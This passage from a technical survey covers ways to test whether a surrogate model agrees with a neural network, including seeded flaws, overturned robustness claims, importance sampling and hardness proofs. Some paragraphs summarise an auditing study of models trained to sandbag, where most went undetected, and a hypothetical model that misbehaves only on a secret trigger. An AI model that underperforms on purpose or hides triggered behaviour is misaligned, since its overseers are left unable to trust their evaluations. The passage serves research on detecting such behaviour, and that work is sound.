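The people who run the search shouldn't plant the seeds, because they will tend to think of disagreements that their search can find. Liu and Yang compared an audit script with a language model on planted flaws. They wrote the script knowing which three kinds of flaw they had planted, and it found all 24. They didn't tell the language model that anyone had planted flaws, but its instructions named the same three kinds of problem to look for. They acknowledge that their study doesn't show how many flaws the model would find without that hint.

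Other parts of their procedure are worth copying. A program drew the flaws at random, and the researchers fixed the answer key and scoring rules before the first audit. They mixed eight clean models in with the flawed ones, so a model's inclusion in the test did not reveal whether it was flawed. A tester who knows that a surrogate contains a seed will be inclined to search until they find it, and d will then measure a more persistent search than the one on the real surrogate. The searches of the seeded and real surrogates therefore need the same budget.

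The auditor also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the clean models, although some of these were real but small irregularities. Searches for disagreements mostly avoid false alarms because the tester can check each hit. Without such a check, an auditor can score well on seeds by reporting nearly everything.

A team that wants the search to fail is likely to plant seeds that are harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five language models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and a second team tried to identify the underperforming ones. Simple methods mostly worked in a practice round, where the first team made only a token effort. In the real round, after 160 hours of work, the second team caught one underperforming model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models. When it was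 also allowed to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one auditing team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

Hostile seeds like these give a low estimate of d for surrogates that nobody has tampered with, and friendly seeds give a high estimate. Someone who extracts an automaton from their own network probably needs seeds that resemble the extraction method's usual mistakes. The disagreements people later found in earlier surrogates from the same method would be a good source. Hostile seeds are more relevant when the surrogate comes from a party with something to hide.

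### Robustness claims that later searches overturned

Research on image classifiers has the longest public record of failed searches that turned out to be misleading. Tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a classifier give the wrong label. Many researchers have proposed defences and supported them by reporting that their own searches for such changes mostly failed. Other researchers then searched again and found changes that the earlier searches had missed.

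In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a single machine-learning conference. They completely overturned six of the defences' claims and partially overturned a seventh. They left out only two accepted defences that came with proofs and one that claimed security only against attackers without access to the network. The two claims that survived were fairly modest. One of those classifiers got only 47% of images right under attack, which was consistent with its developers' claim.

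One explanation was that the developers had used weak searches that weren't adapted to their defences. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with searches designed specifically against them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 such defences from leading conferences and overturned the claims made for all 13. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and reported every one, so they didn't pick the cases by result. If the 13 had been a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the share of such claims that hold up would be 21%.

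By 2025, Carlini and colleagues had counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective. That total includes the 13 from 2020, but nobody has counted the defences it should be compared with to give a failure rate. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle of defences being proposed and then broken. This is partly because researchers seldom test the searches themselves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the false security to unverified code and unequal budgets, and offers a benchmark that ranks search programs under equal conditions.

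These counts reflect the prior as much as the searches. A failed search can't lower the probability that a claim is true, so if at most two in nine claims were true after the developers' searches failed, the prior probability was no higher than that. Image classifiers without a defence are nearly always vulnerable, and earlier defences have a poor record. The prior for a surrogate on a small domain may be much higher.

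Developers of these defences usually keep improving them until the available searches fail. Extraction procedures that repair g also continue until the search fails, so the last search fails whether or not the final surrogate matches, unless the procedure runs out of time first. The disagreements that survive the repairs are the ones the search tends to miss, so a d measured on seeds in an early surrogate will be too high for the final one. The tester can plant new seeds after the last repair and make them resemble the disagreements that were hardest to find, or use a search method that was not used in the repairs.

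### The Bayesian account

The update formula comes from one school of thought about evidence, and others would interpret the same failure differently. To compare them, suppose a million-evaluation search finds all 20 of 20 graded seeds, then fails on a 40-bit surrogate. The tester starts with p = 0.5 and thinks any disagreement is four times as likely to be graded as to be flat.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" is wrong if taken literally, and that its defenders can usually claim at most that the evidence is weak. He measures the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses. A failed search is certain if f and g match and has probability 1 − d if they don't, so the ratio is 1/(1 − d), the odds factor from the update formula. The ratio exceeds 1 whenever d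 is above zero. When d is zero, the ratio is 1 and a failed search is no evidence of a match, just as a net with mesh too wide for small fish comes up without any whether or not the lake has them. Sober treats fishing as an example of an observation selection effect, in which the method of observing affects what can be observed.

A Bayesian tester would also average over the uncertainty in d instead of using its lower limit. With a uniform prior on the detection rate for graded disagreements, finding 20 out of 20 gives a mean rate of 21/22. Combining this with the 6% chance of hitting a flat disagreement gives an overall d of about 0.78, which raises confidence from 0.5 to 0.82.

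Search theory applies the same rule to many possible locations. The searcher gives each location a probability, and failing to find the target in one makes all the others more likely. Here the locations are the kinds of disagreement, along with the possibility that there is none. The failed search lowers the probability of a graded disagreement from 40% to 3% and raises that of a flat one from 10% to 15%, even though it found nothing to suggest a flat one. Running the same search again would be mostly wasted effort.

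Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, objects that this account doesn't fit all of scientific practice. Researchers who study the distant past argue from missing evidence even when they hardly expected to find any. Brewer thinks such arguments are justified because they give researchers a framework for investigating related assumptions. For a surrogate, one such assumption is that the search could have found a disagreement, which researchers can investigate by seeding. Brewer's argument is a good reason to follow up a failed search, but it doesn't establish how confident to be in the surrogate.

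### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2004) assesses how well a test has probed a claim, without giving the claim a probability. On her account, failing to find an error indicates that it is absent if the test would very probably have found it had it existed. She calls such a test severe. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) argues that "sincerely trying" to find flaws "will not suffice", because others must be able to establish how demanding the test was. Seeding meets this requirement, but a report that experts spent three weeks searching doesn't.

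Under severe testing, the failed search on the 40-bit surrogate supports the claim that there is no graded disagreement like the seeded ones, because the search would have found one at least 86% of the time. It doesn't support the claim that f and g agree everywhere, because the search would probably also have failed if there had been a flat disagreement. No amount of seeding changes this, because for any search that leaves most of the domain untried, there is some possible disagreement that it would almost certainly miss.

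A failed search may support only the claim that the surrogate and the network don't disagree in the ways the search would have found. This limit seems reasonable for surrogates, though a critic may find it too strict because the same difficulty applies to established scientific theories. Newton's theory of gravity passed thousands of tests that general relativity would also have passed, so none of them would have exposed the difference between the two. With a surrogate, a tester who can name the kinds of disagreement the search would have found still gives the user useful information.

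Severity does not depend on the prior. Suppose one tester starts with a prior of p = 0.99 and runs a search with d = 0.01, while another starts with p = 0.1 and runs one with d = 0.9. If both searches fail, the first tester ends at 0.99 and the second at 0.53, so the Bayesian formula gives more confidence to the surrogate that has hardly been tested. Mayo argued in *Severe Testing* (2019) that finding well-tested claims and finding highly probable ones are different goals. A Bayesian would reply that the first tester may have had excellent reasons for the prior, such as a proof that covers nearly every case, and that it would be foolish to ignore them.

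Mayo (2025) agrees with her critics that much of the dispute is about whether a method's error probabilities should still count once the data are in. For a search that either finds a disagreement or doesn't, both sides need the same error probability, 1 − d, and would get it from the same seeds. The choice of philosophy therefore affects the wording of the tester's conclusion more than the experiment.

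### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have developed conservative Bayesian inference for people who accept the Bayesian formula but don't trust anyone's full prior. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, call a program "perfect" if it will never fail in a particular operating environment, and ask how the probability of perfection should change as the program runs without failing. The assessor states only the parts of the prior that they can defend, such as the probability of perfection, and the calculation uses the least favourable complete prior that fits.

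This works quite well for random draws. Suppose the tester states only p, and n draws from the reference distribution P show no disagreement. If f and g disagree somewhere, let y be the probability that n draws would miss it. The probability that the next n draws are also clean is then

(p + (1 − p)y²) / (p + (1 − p)y).

The tester doesn't know y, so uses the value that minimizes this probability. For p = 0.5 that value is about 0.41, and the result is 83%. The flat prior of Littlewood and Strigini gives only about 50% for the same question, because it assigns no probability to a rate of exactly zero. A tester who can defend p = 0.5 can therefore be much more confident, even without knowing how large the disagreement rate would be if it isn't zero.

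The probability of perfection, however, may not rise at all. In the least favourable case, any disagreement is so rare that n draws would almost certainly miss it, so y is close to 1 and confidence that D is empty stays at p. The same applies to the failed search on the 40-bit surrogate. If the tester states only that p is 0.5, every possible disagreement might be one that the search can't find, and confidence stays at 0.5. If the tester also states that at least four in five possible disagreements resemble the graded seeds, d is at least 0.8 × 0.86, or 0.69, and confidence rises to 0.76. The full Bayesian calculation gave 0.82 because it used the mean of d instead of its lower limit.

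*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives bounds for failure-free operation that allow for doubt about whether the tests were independent. These bounds would suit a tester whose prompts share templates, but they still require tests that represent actual use, and the inputs of a directed search don't. For the prior, *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* uses the record of earlier systems from the same development process. A team that extracts many surrogates by one method could build such a record from those small enough to check completely. An estimate of the share of disagreements that its searches can't find is harder to justify, because the team can learn about those only from complete checks or from someone else's better search.

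## Estimating rare disagreement rates with weighted search

A plain directed search doesn't give a probability of disagreement, because the tester can't say how likely the search was to try each input. Other searches draw inputs at random with known probabilities. Even if they favour inputs where the network f and the surrogate g probably disagree, the tester can correct for this and estimate the disagreement rate under the reference distribution P.

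### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws n inputs from a second distribution R, the proposal, which gives suspected disagreements more probability than P does. Each disagreement x then counts not as one but as its weight,

w(x) = P(x) / R(x).

The estimate is the average over all n draws, where an input counts as zero if f and g agree on it. If R makes an input 1,000 times as likely as P does, a disagreement on that input counts as 1/1,000.

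The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true rate. A draw from R produces x with probability R(x) and then contributes P(x)/R(x), so the average contribution is

Σ R(x) · P(x)/R(x) = Σ P(x) = P(D), summing over all x in D.

The choice of proposal R does not affect the estimate's average, provided R gives some probability to every input in D that P can produce. If R never produces part of D, the estimate is too low on average by the probability of that part under P.

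Suppose a tester of the 40-bit example already suspects the right pattern. The proposal sets each of the 24 key bits to its pattern value with probability 0.9 and draws the free bits uniformly. About 8% of draws land in D, and each of these has the same weight,

(0.5/0.9)^24 ≈ 7.5 × 10^−7.

In 1,000 draws, the tester expects about 80 hits, which give an estimate equal to the true rate of 6 in 100 million. The typical error is about 11%. Plain sampling needs about 1.5 billion draws for the same precision.

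The tester must find the pattern before using it for importance sampling. In the graded version, the single-bit search reveals it within 41 evaluations. In the flat version, the tester must first draw a string in D, which takes about 17 million uniform draws on average. Flipping each bit of that string in turn then shows which bits matter, because flipping any of those removes the disagreement. Importance sampling therefore does little to help find a flat disagreement, but once the tester has found one, measuring it takes far fewer evaluations.

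### When the proposal is wrong

The table shows what happens to the same 1,000 draws when some of the 24 suspected values are wrong.

| Wrong values | Chance that a draw lands in D | Weight of a hit | Chance that 1,000 draws all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.00000075 | Practically 0% |
| 1 | 0.89% | 0.0000067 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.098% | 0.000061 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.011% | 0.00054 | 90% |
| 12 | 3 in 10 trillion | 211,000 | Practically 100% |

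A randomly guessed pattern has about 12 wrong values. The estimate is still unbiased, because an extremely rare hit would count as 211,000, but almost every run returns zero. The usual standard error is then also zero, as it is for any sample with no disagreements, so the estimate looks exact.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a milder form of the same problem. A proposal that concentrates on a tiny subset of the rare events gives the others enormous weights, which can make the estimate less precise than before. Hilton says the ideal is to raise the probability of all the rare events evenly. If R were P restricted to D, every draw would be a hit with weight P(D), and a single draw would give the exact rate, but building that proposal requires already knowing D.

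High estimates are more reliable than low ones. Contributions can't be negative and their expected value is P(D), the true disagreement rate, so the estimate exceeds 20 times that rate at most 5% of the time. Even with a poor proposal, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least a twentieth of the estimate, but no similar rule gives an upper limit.

The tester can keep every weight at or below 2 by drawing each input from P with probability one half and from R otherwise. If n draws show no disagreement, the rate under P is at most about 6/n at 95% confidence, twice the bound when all n draws come from P. In the 40-bit example, when the guessed pattern is right, this precaution raises the typical error from 11% to about 16%, a small increase in exchange for protection against a wrong guess.

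The tester must know P(x) and R(x) for every input drawn. That is easy for uniform bit strings, but nobody knows the probability that a user will type a particular prompt. The tester can define P with a formula or a generative model, but the estimate then applies to that distribution rather than to the prompts users type.

### Proposals learned from weaker systems

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, sought a proposal distribution for testing agents trained to drive or to control a simulated humanoid. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide many examples, so they trained a predictor on the failures of weaker agents and used it to choose starting conditions in which the final agent was likely to fail. They report finding failures and estimating failure rates in minutes to hours instead of days.

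The method saves time only if weak and strong agents fail in similar situations. If they don't, the estimate can still be unbiased, provided the proposal covers every possible failure, but it may take far longer to become accurate. For surrogates, the obvious equivalent is to learn from disagreements between the network and earlier versions of g. This could work if g improves gradually with training, but it may work badly if an extraction procedure repairs each disagreement it finds, because those that remain may look quite different.

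### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't require a proposal in advance. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones by using the output gap. If ℓ_1 < ℓ_2 < … < ℓ_m are increasing gap levels and the last is the tolerance τ, then

P(D) = P(gap > ℓ_1) × P(gap > ℓ_2 | gap > ℓ_1) × … × P(gap > ℓ_m | gap > ℓ_(m−1)).

The tester draws inputs from P and records what share exceed ℓ_1. The tester then copies the inputs above ℓ_1, changes the copies at random while keeping them above ℓ_1, and records what share of them exceed ℓ_2. The tester repeats this step for each remaining level and multiplies the shares to get the estimate. The random changes must follow a rule, such as the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, that leaves the copies distributed according to P restricted to inputs above the current level.

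In the graded 40-bit example, suitable levels are 16, 19, 21, 22, 23 and 24 matching key bits. The six shares are about 7.6%, 4.4%, 4.2%, 12.9%, 8.3% and 4%, and their product is 6 in 100 million. With 10,000 independent strings at each level, the typical error would be about 10%. If the tester makes 40 random changes to each copy to spread them out, the procedure takes about 2 million evaluations, whereas plain sampling would need 1.7 billion draws for the same error. Splitting doesn't reduce the number of evaluations in the flat version, because it has no intermediate levels.

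Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) used an adaptive form of splitting, which chooses the levels as it runs, to measure the robustness of image classifiers. The method relies on the copies at each level being a fair sample of all inputs above that level. Suppose the inputs with moderately large gaps form two separate clusters, and only the smaller one leads to a disagreement. If no early draw falls in the smaller cluster, and no short series of changes leads there from the larger one, the estimate will be zero or much too low, and the error won't be detectable from the run.

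### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several methods on events with known probabilities. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code and Spanish text. Each distribution draws every token independently. The rare event was the model giving its highest score to one particular token. f and g together can be treated as a single model whose rare output is a disagreement, although the experiments did not include a surrogate.

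For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton estimated reference probabilities from 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could call the model only 2^16 (65,536) times, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero. The reference probabilities are imprecise for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion draws, which gives a typical error of nearly 50%.

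The first importance-sampling method chooses each token independently. It starts from the original distribution P and uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token in each position raises the target's score. It then multiplies each token's probability by exp(s/T), where s is the estimated effect and T controls how strongly the proposal favours high scores. It repeats this with fresh draws and averages the weighted estimates from all the batches.

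Some events depend on combinations of tokens, as when the target's score is high only if the last two tokens are the same. The second method therefore takes a random walk through whole prompts. At each step it proposes a new token for one position, again guided by the gradient, and accepts or rejects the change so that the walk visits prompts in proportion to P(x) · exp(score/T). This expression gives the proposal distribution only up to a constant factor, so the tester also has to estimate that constant. The walk must also run long enough that its current prompt no longer depends on the starting one.

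The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any input that produces the event. Its better version runs the model on n random inputs and records the vector of internal values just before the final scores. It splits each vector into two parts, chosen to be uncorrelated across the sample, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial vectors, about 4.3 billion for the full budget, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. Sorting avoids the need to compute them one by one. The estimate assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the difference between the target's score and the highest score.

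Both importance-sampling methods were more accurate than the split-vector method, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the best single constant for every token, which is effectively what plain sampling does at these probabilities. Of the two importance-sampling methods, choosing tokens independently worked better on the smaller models and the random walk worked better on the larger ones. The ranking also varied with the inputs. The random walk did best on hexadecimal strings, while choosing tokens independently did much better on Spanish. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the input distributions and found qualitatively similar results on the other four.

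Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a three-parameter formula, fitted for each token to the known probabilities of the other 255. This removed estimates of zero, which their measure of error can't handle, and could also correct a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. A tester estimating the rate of a single unknown disagreement has no known probabilities to calibrate against. The comparison therefore shows which methods' estimates carry more information, but not how close an unadjusted estimate is likely to be.

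Wu and Hilton acknowledge that independent tokens and single-token events are both unrealistic. The comparison may also understate what importance sampling can do. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary by the Alignment Research Center, where they did the work, says that more advanced sampling methods might have performed better. It adds that splitting could be adapted to this setting but would still have to find examples of the event.

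Finding examples can be infeasible even when their probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input, a random-looking 256-bit number. No known method can find an input that produces a chosen hash in a reasonable time. Importance sampling would therefore estimate the probability of that hash as zero, while treating the hash as random gives 2^−256. For this reason, they remain interested in activation extrapolation despite its weaker results.

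### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center has since developed the idea of estimating probabilities from a network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Their joint probability is 10^−18, so it would take about 10^18 random draws to observe the catastrophe once. A tester who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million draws in total, and multiply the results.

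The Center conjectures that structure can always replace sampling in this way, and calls this the matching sampling principle. For every type of network, there should be an estimator that, given a suitable explanation of a particular network and the computing time of n runs, has an average squared error no larger than that of random sampling with n inputs. The explanation can be about as long as the list of the network's parameters, and needn't make sense to a person. The principle requires accuracy on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

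The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the Center hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs of n bits, and its known structure suggests an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^n, because there is no known reason to infer the other outputs from those 100. A mechanistic estimate can differ from this only if the explanation justifies it. The probability therefore depends on the explanation and on assumptions such as independence, not on the sample being representative.

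Matching the accuracy of random sampling is easy when an event is very rare. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that guessing zero for such an event has a tiny squared error. If the rate is p, that error is p², while n random draws have an average squared error of about p/n, so guessing zero is better whenever n is below 1/p. In the 40-bit example, guessing zero beats a million random draws by a factor of 17. An estimator could therefore match sampling without detecting the disagreement at all. The Center expects its estimators to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but that is an additional hope and not part of the principle.

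David Matolcsi, who used to work at the Center, doubts that the method can give useful probabilities for real inputs. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he imagines a model that misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, where each property appears in two of 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in 8 of every trillion prompts. But rude prompts may well tend to be untrue too, and because this correlation comes from the people writing the prompts, analyzing the model's structure might not reveal it. He reports the Center's reply that an estimator needs only as much information as the model itself has, but says that after a year there he still couldn't explain what that means.

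He also describes a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. Even a perfect estimator would give an extremely low probability of bad behavior under any input distribution the tester could write down. That estimate would be correct, but it wouldn't protect against someone who factors the number and enters the factors.

### Results for random networks

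His criticism predates the Center's main results. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks with random, untrained weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Its method summarizes the values at each layer by their means, covariances and some higher-order statistics that measure departures from a bell curve. It then calculates the next layer's statistics from these and the weights, without running any inputs through the network.

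For a fixed number of layers and suitable activation functions, the fastest version provably reaches a given small error in less time than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments on networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, it was roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

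One experiment estimated the probability that an internal value exceeded a high threshold, using a method that took about as much computation as 5,695 random draws. For probabilities around 2 in a million, the method's typical error was below 30%. Plain sampling would need about 6 million draws to do as well. The method still beat the alternatives at probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million. This is strong evidence that sampling isn't always the best way to estimate the probability of a rare event, even when there are no examples of it.

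It doesn't yet provide a test for surrogates, because its guarantees hold for random networks and the networks people want to replace are trained. The closest experiment in the paper trained a small network to imitate a larger random one by reducing a calculated estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because the guarantees don't cover partly trained networks.

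Handling trained networks requires the explanations that the principle assumes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says the Center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Real inputs are another gap. *Where did D go* notes that all the results it reviews fix the input distribution before the estimator runs. The 2026 account says the Center has spent very little time on real data, though it now sees the topic as a series of manageable technical questions. The Center has also opened a public contest to improve its estimators, with at least $100,000 in prizes, but this too is for random networks.

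### Extrapolating from the largest gaps

A tester with only a random sample can estimate how quickly gaps become rarer as they get larger, then extrapolate to gaps larger than any in the sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this with prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each prompt, they estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful response, even if such responses were rare. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of prompts, and they used the trend to forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

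In a million uniform draws from the graded 40-bit example, about 772 strings match at least 20 key bits, 139 match at least 21, and 18 match at least 22. A straight line through the logarithms of these counts predicts 0.44 complete matches per million. The true figure is 0.06, so the forecast errs on the safe side, at about seven times too high. It is too high because the counts fall faster as the number of matches rises. If they fell more slowly near the end, the forecast would be too low.

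The forecast depends on the trend continuing past the last observation, which the sample can't confirm. In the flat version, a sample of this size usually contains only gaps of zero, so there is no trend to extend. Someone who plants a disagreement can avoid leaving a trend that would reveal it.

### Kinds of disagreement not yet seen

A sample that already contains disagreements raises another question: how likely is the next draw to show a new kind? Good-Turing estimation, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed, gives a simple answer. If f_1 kinds have appeared exactly once in n independent draws, the probability that the next draw shows a new kind is about

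f_1 / n.

Any of the n draws could have come last, and it would then have shown a new kind of disagreement exactly when no other draw showed the same kind. This is true of f_1 of the draws, so the estimate is f_1/n. If 10,000 inputs reveal seven kinds of disagreement and four of those appear only once, the estimate is 4 in 10,000. When no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, and the tester should report an upper limit instead.

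Böhme (2018) applied this idea to fuzzing, treating the parts of a program that an input reaches as species. If every input that triggers an unknown error also reaches a new part of the program, the chance of reaching a new part is an upper limit on the chance of finding such an error. For surrogates, the tester could group inputs by the path they take through an automaton or tree. The limit fails if a disagreement occurs on a path already seen, which is likely when g is too simple and treats different inputs alike.

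The formula also needs independent draws from an unchanging distribution, but most fuzzers use what they find to choose later inputs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, showed that the standard estimates are then much too low, because the probability of finding a given error rises as the search progresses. An engineer who relies on them may stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. In the graded 40-bit example, a random one-bit change to a uniformly drawn string lands in D with a probability of 6 in 100 million, but once the search has matched 23 key bits, the probability is one in 40, so an average over the early steps is almost useless for estimating the probability at later ones.

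Böhme and colleagues developed estimators that allow for this effect. A tester can also freeze the search so that it stops learning, then draw a fresh set of inputs from it. The Good-Turing estimate is valid for those draws, but it still describes inputs from the search rather than from P. To estimate the disagreement rate under P, the tester needs to know how likely the frozen search was to generate each input and weight each disagreement accordingly.

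## Checking every input, and why it is hard

An exhaustive check needs no reference distribution and has no error probability. The simplest one runs f and g on every input in the domain.

At a million comparisons a second, a tester can check every string in the 40-bit example in about 13 days. The check finds all 65,536 disagreements in both the flat and graded versions, and gives the exact disagreement rate. A thousand machines would finish in under 20 minutes. But every extra bit doubles the work, and the work grows even faster for other kinds of input.

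| Domain | Number of inputs | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 prompts of two tokens | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
| GPT-2 prompts of three tokens | 127 trillion | 4 years |
| Strings of 8 symbols (26 letters and two brackets) | 378 billion | 4 days |
| Strings of 10 symbols (26 letters and two brackets) | 296 trillion | 9 years |
| Strings of 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| Strings of 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^16 years |
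| Grey images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades | 10^1888 | Over 10^1874 years |

A tester who knows something about the models can sometimes skip most of the inputs. In the 40-bit example, if the definitions of f and g show that neither uses the 16 free bits, checking 2^24 strings is enough and takes 17 seconds. The tester has to get this from the definitions, because a million runs in which a bit made no difference don't prove that it never does.

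### Turning a logical formula into a disagreement

For some pairs of models, there are methods that can determine whether f and g ever disagree without trying the inputs one by one. But a method that was fast for every pair would also solve a famous problem in logic.

Take three variables that can each be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and the formula

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃).

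The satisfiability problem asks whether any choice of values makes a formula like this true. A small neural network can compute the formula using ReLU units, the most common kind, which output max(0, z) for an input z. *Revisiting Differential Verification* builds the pieces as follows:

- "not a" is 1 − a
- "a or b or c" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

Each bracket in the formula then equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't. Let f be ReLU(s − 2), where s is the sum of the three brackets, so f outputs 1 when all three are true and 0 otherwise. Let the surrogate g output 0 on every input.

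On the input (0, 0, 0), the first bracket is false, so s is 2 and both models output 0. On (1, 0, 0), all three brackets are true, so f outputs 1 and the models disagree. f and g disagree on five of the eight inputs, exactly those that make the formula true.

The same construction works for any formula of this form and needs only about one ReLU unit per bracket. A formula with 100 variables and 400 brackets becomes a network that would run in a fraction of a second. A method that could always tell quickly whether such a network ever disagrees with a surrogate that outputs 0 could therefore also tell quickly whether any such formula is satisfiable. Nobody has found a method that does this in half a century of trying.

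### NP and coNP

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps is at most some fixed power of that length.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate checkable in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in NP because the certificate can be a list of values that make the formula true. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a certificate. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, which makes it one of the hardest in the class.

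Satisfiability is NP-complete, and the construction above translates it into the question of whether f and g disagree anywhere. For inputs made of bits, this question is therefore NP-complete too, and the opposite question, whether f and g agree everywhere, is coNP-complete.

Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves NP-complete problems, though nobody has proved it. Most also believe that NP and coNP are different classes. If so, some pairs of models agree on every input but have no short proof of this that others could check. A disagreement always has a short proof, which is an input on which the models differ.

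Networks usually accept fractions as well as bits, and this complicates the argument. In the example above, the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) makes every bracket equal to 1, so f outputs 1 whether or not the formula is satisfiable. *Revisiting Differential Verification* deals with this by adding an output for each variable,

b − x + ReLU(2x − 1),

where b is a small number. For x between 0 and 1, this is positive only if x is within b of 0 or 1. With b = 0.1, it is 0.05 at x = 0.05 but −0.4 at x = 0.5. Requiring all these outputs to be positive rules out the misleading fractions.

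### The proofs for two networks

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* proved in 2021 that it is coNP-complete to decide whether the outputs of two ReLU networks always stay within a tolerance τ of each other. Earlier work had shown that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a network N satisfies a given list of linear conditions on N's input and output. The proof turns this problem into a comparison of two networks. The first is N, and the second is N with an extra term added to its output that is at least τ exactly when all the conditions hold. The two networks therefore differ by τ or more on exactly the inputs that satisfy the conditions.

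That part of the proof shows that finding a disagreement is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The other part has to show that the problem is itself in NP, and here the 2021 proof had a gap. It used the disagreeing input as the certificate, but a certificate must be short, and the proof didn't show that the input's coordinates could be written with few enough digits. In 2024, *Revisiting Differential Verification* pointed out this gap, along with the same gap in an earlier, well-known proof about single networks, and explained how to repair it, so the theorem still holds. The repaired proof uses a certificate that lists which ReLU units are on and which are off. Once these are fixed, both networks are linear, and linear programming can find the largest difference between their outputs in polynomial time.

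The 2024 paper also showed that an exhaustive check is no easier in the worst case when the two networks are compared by label instead of by score. The 2021 proof doesn't carry over directly, because a label changes only when another score is strictly higher. The new proof uses two labels, and the first network always scores label 1 higher than label 2. The second network computes a number d that is negative exactly when all the conditions hold, and scores the labels d and −d. The two networks therefore give different labels on exactly the inputs that satisfy the conditions.

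### Recurrent networks and strings of any length

A recurrent network can take input strings of any length, so no tester can try them all. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent ReLU network and a finite automaton agree on every string. The proof concerns networks and automata that assign probabilities to strings instead of accepting or rejecting them.

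The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the task of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Later researchers showed that a recurrent network can run any program by storing the program's memory in the digits of its internal values. Marzouk uses such a network, with a unit that stays at 0 while the program runs and becomes 1 when it stops. The strings consist of a single repeated letter, and until the program stops, the network assigns equal probability to repeating the letter and to ending the string. A one-state automaton assigns these equal probabilities at every step. The two models agree on all strings exactly when the program never stops, so an algorithm that decided whether they agree would also solve the halting problem.

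So no algorithm can compute a distance between the two models in every case, since a distance of zero would mean that they agree. Marzouk also shows that no algorithm can always decide whether the network gives a probability above a given cutoff to at least one string that an automaton accepts. Khmelnitsky and colleagues address a similar problem when they search for forbidden strings in networks that accept or reject.

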